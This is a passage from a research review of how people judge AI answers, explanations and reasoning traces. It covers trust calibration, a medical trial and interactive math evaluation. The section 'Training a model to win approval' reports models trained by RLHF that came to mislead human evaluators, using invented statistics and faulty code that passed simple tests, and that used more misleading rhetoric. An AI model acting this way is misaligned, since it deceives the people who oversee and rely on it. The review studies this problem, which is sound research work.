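People can adjust their trust in a model when they learn how often it has been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, an older model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student was not confident about.

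Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in a real situation.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability rating, with feedback | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Reliability rating, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Persuaded in the fifth conversation, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
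| Persuaded in the fifth conversation, without feedback | 90% | 89% |

Without feedback, students' reliability ratings for the two advisers did not differ to a statistically significant degree. But when asked how often each adviser had said something incorrect, they rated the unreliable one significantly higher, at 4.0 out of 7 compared with 3.0 for the reliable one. They were still as likely to accept the unreliable adviser's answer in the fifth conversation as the reliable adviser's.

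The two experiments took place at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment that randomly assigned students to receive feedback or no feedback. In the final question, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence. With feedback, a previously reliable model persuaded 67% of students and a previously unreliable one persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

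A rater who isn't told whether a trace's answer was right is in much the same position as the students without feedback. Only errors the rater notices can affect their trust, as they did when Park and colleagues planted errors in traces.

### Traces that suit models and traces that suit readers

A low clarity rating can also mislead researchers if they take it to mean that a trace is of little use to a model. Bhambri and colleagues trained four models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. Readers found DeepSeek-R1's traces the least clear, but those traces were the best training material for three of the four models.

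Readers found DeepSeek-R1's traces the most demanding. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the mental demand of reading them at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries of those traces and 2.31 for traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. The frustration ratings were 4.58, 2.04 and 2.42, respectively.

Readers gave the highest clarity ratings to the program's traces, which were correct by construction, so clarity ratings tracked correctness to some extent in this study. But these traces were also short and regular, so the ratings do not show that readers recognised their correctness. The researchers did not ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones.

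The gap between clarity and usefulness for training is easier to explain, because a trace full of repeated checks and abandoned attempts may teach a model more but is also longer to read. People liked the program's correct traces best, yet training on them led to some of the lowest accuracy for all four models. Developers who chose training data by readers' ratings would have chosen poor material for all four.

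The paper gives the number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in others, though its description of four groups of 25 supports 100. The main table labels its ratings as medians, but several of them cannot be. Each person rated mental demand once, using a whole number, so the median for 25 people would also be a whole number, not 4.65. The figures are probably averages, though 4.65 cannot be the exact average of 25 whole numbers either.

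In the paper's statistical tests, mental demand did not differ significantly between DeepSeek-R1's traces and their summaries, which is hard to reconcile with ratings of 4.65 and 2.87. Clarity differed significantly in every comparison with DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the clarity ranking is more reliable than the exact ratings or the mental-demand results.

### Training a model to win approval

The relationship between ratings and correctness may also change when developers train a model on the ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, training may reward the convincing style, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* conjectured.

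*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now old. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. People then judged each model's outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the arguments had the passage but only three minutes per question, while the 10 who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

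For the passage questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another trained on judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they imitated human checking by rewarding programs that passed two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
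|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong outputs using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People spent as much time as before on the passage questions and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become less careful.

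The evaluators' comments help to explain the numbers. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its arguments were more consistent after training. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

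For comparison, the researchers trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code for the passage questions and found that it cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to find the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good without checking it against the text. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

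Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. In the one version of the experiment they repeated, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

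Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique titled *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators without time to check a long document. Both situations are realistic, but a developer who could supply the missing text would normally do so.

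The dispute is about how often normal training would produce such a model, and it does not change the results of the human evaluation. People approved of more answers after training even though the answers were not correct more often, so their approval was a poor measure of the model's progress. The experiment is best read as an example of what can happen when the reward depends on how an argument sounds and the model has no good way to find the right answer.

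*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that satisfaction with a model's responses rose after RLHF, while its language became more misleading. More than 80% of the responses then received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications and true but misleading statements.

### Why fluent explanations get high ratings

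A reader who cannot check the physics in a trace can still notice whether it is orderly, detailed and confident. When a person wrote the explanation, these qualities are often sensible clues to correctness, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to explain it smoothly. They are less useful with language models, which can explain a wrong answer fluently.

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length does not make the answer more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

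Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probability each model gave to its answer. They call the difference between the two the calibration gap. In their illustrative example, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, but a reader of the explanation gives that answer 0.95. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than readers' confidence does.

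Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low. Readers could use information about uncertainty when the text included it. Their earlier overconfidence was partly a reasonable response to explanations that were worded with equal certainty about everything.

An explanation can also make people more willing to rely on an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a model that was right half the time. When the model's answer was correct and came without sources, adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. According to Palod and colleagues' account of the study, explanations also increased reliance on wrong answers. In interviews for the same project, one participant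 called explanations "very important for having reliability on the answer".

Explanations sometimes contain evidence against their own conclusions. One response in that study contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Checking for contradictions was therefore useful but limited, since the other nine explanations for wrong answers had none. It becomes less useful if models learn in training to argue for wrong answers without contradicting themselves, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

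Ease of reading cannot explain every high rating. Bhambri and colleagues' participants found DeepSeek-R1's traces harder to follow than summaries, yet Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more answers with that model's full traces (64.5%) than with summaries (58.5%). The tasks and readers differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Palod and colleagues think traces may persuade people by resembling an expert's working. A reader may be impressed by a page of calculations without understanding them, in which case length and visible effort would matter more than clarity.

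### When clarity is what matters

Ratings are the right measure when the question is about the reader's experience. Suppose a teacher has two correct traces for the problem about Betty's wallet, one with five short steps and another that repeats the same calculation for a page. Both score the same on answer accuracy, and a proof checker could accept both, so the teacher has to ask pupils which one they find easier to follow.

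The question should be narrow enough that a high rating has a clear meaning. Bhambri and colleagues asked whether readers could follow each step without confusion, which is easier to interpret than asking whether the reasoning was good. The readers should also resemble the people who will use the trace. Even then, the rating measures only whether readers felt they understood the trace. To test whether they did, the teacher could ask them to solve a similar problem without it.

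People's own reports are also valuable for assessing frustration and mental effort. If two displays lead to equally accurate judgements but one leaves readers exhausted, that is a good reason to choose the other. Scores on a short test would not reveal the difference if people managed to keep going until the end.

Trust ratings measure how much people trust a system, which may affect whether they use it. To learn whether that trust is justified, researchers also need to know how often the system is right. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw pairs of answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants did not always trust it more.

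The wording of a trust question affects whether researchers can compare trust with accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues asked for the probability that an answer was correct, which can be compared directly with the percentage of answers that were correct. If people give a set of answers an average probability of 80% and only 60% are right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. A score of 5 out of 7 on "I trust this system" doesn't allow this calculation because it does not correspond to any particular level of accuracy.

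## What changes when people work with the model?

Most of the participants so far judged text that a model had written in advance. People who work with a model also decide what to ask, what to leave out and when to stop. A test with fixed questions doesn't let them make these decisions.

### Rating a whole conversation

Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, developed an early method for studying such conversations. With their online tool, CheckMate, people chat with a model about a mathematical problem and then rate everything it wrote. The participants, who used it in April 2023, ranged from undergraduates to professors of mathematics. Each chose an area, such as number theory or topology, and went through these steps:

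1. Read a statement to prove, and rate how likely they were to prove it alone.
2. Ask a model for help, in up to 20 exchanges, and stop when satisfied or ready to give up.
3. Rate each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness, and again for helpfulness.
4. Do the same with two other models, on a new problem each time, and then rank the three models as assistants.

The models were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now very old. Participants used them in random order without knowing which was which, so GPT-4's reputation could not raise its ratings.

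Every point on the scales had a label. For correctness, 6 meant completely correct, 2 meant several critical errors, and 0 meant that the reply contained no mathematics, as when a model replied to a thank-you. For helpfulness, 6 meant definitely helpful, 3 meant unlikely to help or hurt, and 0 meant actively harmful. Participants who already knew a proof had to imagine how helpful the reply would be to a student seeing the problem for the first time, so some helpfulness ratings are predictions about other people.

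Volunteers submitted 25 entries containing 261 exchanges on problems from a collection of university-level theorems. To protect privacy, the researchers did not track identities, so one person may have submitted more than one entry. Only 15 entries included a usable ranking of all three models. GPT-4 came first most often, and nobody ranked it last.

### What people asked for

Four of the researchers sorted the participants' messages into ten types. Over 90% of the first messages about a problem did one of four things:

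- ask for a definition, such as that of a Hall subgroup
- ask a general question about the mathematics involved
- paste in the whole problem
- ask for help with a single step.

Later messages varied more. Participants asked what a symbol meant, why the model had taken a step, or whether a claim still held under different conditions. They also asked for examples and pointed out mistakes, either directly or by asking a doubtful question. People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step.

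Most benchmarks give the model the whole problem once, which is only one of these ten types of message. Participants rated definitions among the most helpful replies, but the models did poorly when someone corrected them. A model would apologise, repeat its mistake, receive another correction and apologise again. Collins and colleagues call these exchanges "frustration cycles", and a test that asks each question once cannot reveal them.

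The categories are a first attempt. Only one person labelled each message, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed, though the team discussed doubtful cases.

Ratings also fell, on average, as conversations went on. This could happen even if the models' replies didn't get worse, because participants tended to stop once they had rated a reply above 4 on both scales or below 2 on both. The longest conversations were therefore often those in which the model was partly right, and they count for more in an average over all replies because they contain more replies.

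### Wrong but helpful, right but unhelpful

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (0.83), but some replies scored well on only one of the scales. One participant gave a GPT-4 reply 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. The reply was full of errors, but someone able to repair the details could use it because it had the structure of a correct proof and named a theorem that the proof needed.

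Other replies were correct but of little use. When a participant asked how to find a particular polynomial, GPT-4 listed four general steps for finding any polynomial and offered to help if the participant gave more details. A single rating of overall quality would have hidden the difference between this reply and the flawed but useful proof.

The correlation of 0.83 is between the correctness and helpfulness ratings that the same person gave to the same reply. It shows that people found replies helpful when they believed them to be correct, which is weaker than showing that correct replies were helpful. A participant who didn't notice an error could give a wrong proof high marks on both scales, which would raise the correlation.

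Some participants who had doubted that they could solve a problem alone rated wrong proofs as completely correct. William Hart, a number theorist on the team, examined examples. In one, the model had treated a matrix as equal to its transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal), which isn't true in general. In another, it had given a polynomial the wrong degree. The paper gives no rate for these misjudgements, so it is unclear how many of the 261 pairs of ratings they affected. A formal proof checker could have caught the errors, but only after someone had translated the model's replies into the checker's language.

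About a month later, the researchers asked some participants how they had dealt with doubtful replies. One admitted to being "often too lazy to check the model's lengthy response". The same person had asked for a more precise version of a formula, accepted the model's answer, and didn't discover it was false until reviewing the conversation to rate it. Rating the replies may therefore have made some participants more careful than they would be in ordinary use.

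Collins and colleagues suggest having outside experts also rate the conversations. This would separate whether a reply was correct from whether the person using it could tell, two questions that their study combines.

### What experts learned by asking follow-up questions

Three experts on the team also questioned GPT-4 without rating scales. They knew which model they were using and chose their questions as they went along.

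Hart asked GPT-4 to show that the equation 1 + *aⁿ* = 2*ᵐ* has no solutions in whole numbers when *n* and *m* are greater than 1. The model correctly derived that *a* must be odd and rewrote *aⁿ* in a form that would reveal the remainder after division by 4, but then used this form as though it stood for 1 + *aⁿ*. When Hart asked it to correct itself, it did not find the mistake. Each time it started again, its strategy was good, but it made a new algebra mistake. Hart could see that the model's planning was sound despite these mistakes, whereas an automatic score would have recorded only a series of failures.

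Wenda Li tested whether GPT-4 had merely memorised a proof that a random quantity has a probability of at most 1/*k*² of lying *k* or more standard deviations from its average. GPT-4 recognised this famous result. Li then asked whether the proof still worked for particular values of *k*, including √2 − 1 and √2 − 2. GPT-4 answered correctly and pointed out that the proof fails for √2 − 2, which is negative. A model that could only recite the proof would probably have failed this test. Follow-up questions are therefore one way to address Nwadike and colleagues' worry that a model may solve a problem by completing a familiar pattern.

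Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, asked GPT-4 for mathematical examples with certain properties. The model usually named an example and then justified it, even when the example was wrong. Asking it to describe a strategy before giving an example helped only a little.

Models overcame these weaknesses long ago, and current ones can do this kind of algebra and prove far harder theorems. The method is still useful because a researcher can put a new model through the same procedure and ask harder questions. Its main limit is still that each expert followed up whatever seemed interesting, so the case studies show that a weakness exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is.

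### A medical trial with 1,298 people

CheckMate recorded what people thought of the help they received, but it did not test whether they ended up with a correct proof, and it had no group working without a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, measured what people achieved and included a control group.

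The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, imagined themselves in everyday medical situations. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

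Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

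| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

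People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Fewer than 34.5% of the models' users named one, which implies that no more than about 48% of the control group did.

The scoring rule makes the gap between models and people look somewhat larger. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was a match, which favored answers that listed several possibilities, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The rule cannot explain why the models' users did worse than the control group, because it applied to both groups.

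Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

The table shows two drops in the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared. Averaged over the three models, the share fell from 95% when the model had the whole scenario to 69% when it had only what a participant told it. It fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

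The problem about Betty's wallet can illustrate the first loss. If someone asks a model for help with it but forgets to mention the grandparents, the model can reason correctly and still conclude that Betty needs $35. Each step of its reasoning is valid, so a step checker or a careful reader of the trace would have to see the original problem to find the error.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of these, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

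Leaving out one detail could change the model's advice. Two participants described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages. GPT-4o also didn't ask the second participant how quickly the headache had started, as a doctor would have.

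The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model focused on a minor detail in the participant's message, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency line, though the participants were in the UK.

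Participants had little basis for deciding which of the models' suggestions to ignore, and this helps explain the second loss. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant, so it was reasonable to ignore some. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have relied on the model's manner, and one of them explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

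Some people managed the conversation well. One participant reached the right conclusion even though the model had initially misread the symptoms of kidney stones. Another held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common these patterns were, but researchers can look for them in the other 1,770.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

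Trials like this are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the participants with a language model that plays the user. Bean and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times.

| | Model alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
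| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients lost some information, since they named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone, but they still did better than people. They also had trouble with different scenarios, so their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find easy. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship between the simulated and human scores. For choosing a course of action, the relationship was weak. When the simulated score for a scenario was 10 points higher, the human score was only about 2 or 3 points higher, with wide margins of error.

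The simulated patients were also too much alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right course of action or none did. This is probably because the same model played every patient, with the same instructions and constant access to the full case description. Nothing in that setup would lead a simulated patient to forget a symptom, lose patience or withhold a symptom as a test.

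Models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well their users would do. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

Research outside medicine supports the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which a model acts on a user's behalf. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or vague, so the models succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

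Tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate how often a model succeeds with real people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), models never succeeded with simulated users on the hardest tasks, but succeeded with real people in 30.8% of attempts. On tasks where the simulated success rate was 60%, the rate with real people was 39.0%. Researchers therefore cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

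### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using three models that are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit. No trial seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models and real participants, so the 34.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for today's systems.

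There is reason to expect some improvement, because a model that asked better questions could recover much of what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient says and what a model needs the "preformulation gap", and notes that doctors close it by taking a history. It cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

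People seem to welcome clarifying questions from a model. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary model with a version that asked for more context before answering. They preferred the second version and found it more helpful. The comparison measured preference, so it does not show that they made better decisions.

Researchers have also begun to test chatbots with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. These results are encouraging about safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot left patients better off.

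Newer models may also differ in ways that depend on the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent failures to judge urgency come from how researchers ask the question. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would phrase their questions or what they would do with the answers.

### Do people know how well they did?

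Bean and colleagues' participants received no marks after each scenario. Most people who use a model get no such feedback either, so they have to judge for themselves whether its help has led them to the right answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes this judgement more accurate.

Their 559 participants in the United States solved ten logical-reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants had to send the model at least one message about each problem and could then continue the conversation as long as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions and registered their predictions in advance:

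- Answer only: GPT-5 gave its answer without any reasoning.
- Summary: GPT-5 gave a summary of its reasoning with the answer.
- Full trace: gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, showed its whole trace, and participants then pressed a button if they wanted to see its answer.

After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved.

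| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust slightly but did not raise scores. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the same model produced the answers in both conditions.

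Participants with full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either other group, but the traces may not be the reason, because this group also used a different model. The researchers had chosen problems on which both models scored 5 out of 10, but participants could ask follow-up questions, and the two models may have handled those differently. The button was another difference. The result therefore applies to one open model with one kind of display and does not show that a full trace from GPT-5 would have lowered scores.

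Every group overestimated its score, by 1.74 problems when shown answers alone, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. The groups' estimates were almost the same, so the full-trace group's larger gap came from its lower scores. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was about 0.1 or lower in every group, so participants with higher estimates were hardly more likely to have done well.

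Fernandes and colleagues also assessed the confidence ratings with the Brier score, which is the average of:

(confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A person who always said 50% would score 0.25. The three groups averaged 0.289, 0.296 and 0.342, in the order of the table, so their confidence was a worse guide to whether their answers were right than a constant 50% would have been.

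The choice of problems probably made the overconfidence larger. The researchers deliberately included questions that the models got wrong, and both models failed on half of the final set. Someone used to a reliable assistant would have had little reason to expect this. If the model had been right on nine problems out of ten, the same estimate of about 8 might have been accurate or even too low. The study shows that people did not notice how often this model was wrong, not that people generally overrate themselves when using AI.

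The study also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the help raised or lowered scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two earlier experiments by Fernandes and other colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants. In the first, people using a model scored about 3 points above a reference level for the test, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People can therefore benefit from a model and still misjudge their performance. Software developers have similarly misjudged their own speed when using AI.

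### How participants used the reasoning

Participants' comments suggest why the summaries and traces did so little for accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues sorted descriptions of how people had used the chatbot into recurring patterns:

| | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the model as the main source of answers | 27.5% | 35.3% |
| Used the reasoning as a guide through the problem | 39.2% | 31.1% |
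| Worked out an answer first, then compared | 28.6% | 20.8% |
| Found the trace a burden | – | 10.4% |

One person who relied on the model "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another asked the model to shorten its full traces, in effect turning them into summaries. Only about a quarter of the participants said they worked out their own answer before comparing it with the model's.

The researchers think this last approach is the most promising, and suggest that a display should prompt people for their own view while the model is still working. That idea is reasonable to test, but the study did not assign people to work this way, and those who did may have been better at logic to begin with.

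Asking people whether they think critically is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Participants also completed a questionnaire about how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when working with AI, and those who reported more care overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.15 to 0.18). Lim and colleagues' question about whether people would verify a trace has the same weakness, since it also relies on self-report.

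Fernandes and colleagues also examined why people overestimated their scores. Participants who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting tended to overestimate more, and this accounted for the overestimation better than trust did. The researchers suggest that people mistake a pleasant exchange for evidence of their own success. But participants answered the questions about enjoyment after estimating their scores, so thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy the exchange more.

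### Control and comparability

When people can ask a model whatever they like, researchers no longer control the problem it receives. Two of Collins and colleagues' 54 problems turned out to contain errors, which the team left in to see whether anyone would notice. Participants who knew the theorems tended to correct the statements in their heads, and some typed only a theorem's name, so the model never received the faulty version. A fixed test would have given every model the same faulty statements.

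The models' scores also depended on who used them and for what. In number theory, GPT-4's replies averaged 3.15 for correctness, about the same as InstructGPT's (3.16) and below ChatGPT's (3.55). These averages don't establish that GPT-4 was no better at number theory, because each covers only five or six problems, and participants gave the models different problems and asked them different questions.

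Large groups and random assignment let Bean and colleagues compare the models fairly, even though no two conversations were the same. They needed 2,400 responses, and working with live systems caused considerable trouble. GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes failed to reply in time, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. Sixteen months passed between the end of data collection and publication, whereas a benchmark can produce a score for a new model within hours.

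Saved conversations partly make up for this, since other researchers can analyse them later. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reused some of the longest conversations from the medical trial to study how the models treated people. Two raters used a checklist designed for doctors, without knowing which model had written the replies. They still had to interpret what they read. When a model failed to respond, one rater took it for a technical problem and the other for "hostile" behaviour.

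Fixed text is usually the better choice for comparing two displays of the same reasoning, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with interactive traces. To predict what people will achieve with a model, researchers need to study conversations between the two, and they learn most if they also test the model alone on the same problems. Bean and colleagues needed the models' solo scores to tell whether participants failed because the models lacked the medical knowledge or because that knowledge never reached the final answer.

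## How can comments and scores be combined?

In the medical trial, the scores showed that people did badly with the models' help, and the transcripts helped explain why. In a mixed-methods design, researchers plan the study so that qualitative and quantitative evidence inform one conclusion. A paper that reports both kinds of evidence has not combined them if every quotation could be deleted without changing any of its conclusions.

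### Three designs

Social scientists distinguish three basic mixed-methods designs:

| Design | What researchers do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Collect scores and comments at the same time | See whether they agree |
| Explanatory sequential | Collect scores, then interview people | Find out why the scores came out as they did |
| Exploratory sequential | Interview people, then build a scale or checklist | Find out what to measure |

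In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) used something close to a convergent design. Their tool, Hippo, displays a model's reasoning as a branching diagram of topics, which people can edit before the model writes its answer. For example, someone planning a spring holiday could delete the branch about beaches. Sixteen people compared Hippo with a plainer display that also let them edit the reasoning, and rated Hippo significantly higher for control, making sense of the reasoning, and awareness of the model's assumptions. In their comments, they said they valued being able to see the reasoning.

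The ratings and comments agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same people describing the same experience. Both are self-reports, and a question about where to go on holiday has no correct answer, so neither could show whether people made better decisions. A match between the comments and a performance measure, such as the number of errors found, would be stronger evidence.

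The *ReTrace* study, for example, used interviews to explain scores. Its 18 participants gave ratings and answered three questions with known answers: whether the model's response was correct, at what point the model became confident, and what percentage of the reasoning went to verification. Each session ended with an interview. The researchers lost one recording, but they found six themes in the other 17 interviews and used them to explain the results.

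Each interview took place right after the tasks, so the researchers could not ask about patterns that appeared only once they had everyone's scores. In a stricter explanatory design, they would analyse the scores first and then choose whom to interview. They might pick people who liked a display but misjudged the answer, and ask what they had been looking at. However, participants may have forgotten by then.

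Chu, Kim and Yi (2025), in *Think Together and Work Better*, used comments to build a scoring checklist. Four experts in journalism or English writing thought aloud about what makes a good summary of a news article, using sample summaries and their scores. Four language models used the same material to list features of a good summary. A model then grouped all these points and turned them into yes-or-no questions. Another model answered the questions about new summaries, and each summary's score was its number of "yes" answers.

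Chu and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings. The experts' points worked better for judging coherence and fluency, while the models' points worked better for factual consistency and relevance. Combining the two worked best.

The same procedure could produce a checklist for reasoning traces. A teacher thinking aloud about Betty's wallet might say, "I keep looking for where the $55 went." The checklist could then include the question "Does the trace use every result it calculates?", which researchers might not have thought of themselves. A weakness of counting "yes" answers is that an unused result would lower a trace's score as much as a false sum.

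### From comments to themes

All three designs require researchers to interpret what people said, and thematic analysis is a common way to do this. The steps below roughly follow the version that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published in 2006. Suppose 20 people have commented on the trace about Betty's wallet.

1. Read all the comments before labelling any of them.
2. Give each relevant passage a short label, called a code. "I kept looking for the $55" might get the code "result not used", and "It was set out neatly, so I didn't check the sums" might get "neatness replaces checking".
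3. Group related codes into possible themes. A useful theme makes a claim, such as "readers check less when the layout looks careful". "Layout" alone is only a topic.
4. Reread the comments to test each theme, looking especially for people who don't fit it. Someone may have checked every sum because the layout made checking easy.
5. Define each theme in a sentence or two, so that another person could recognise it.
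6. Write up the themes with quotations, including some from people who don't fit.

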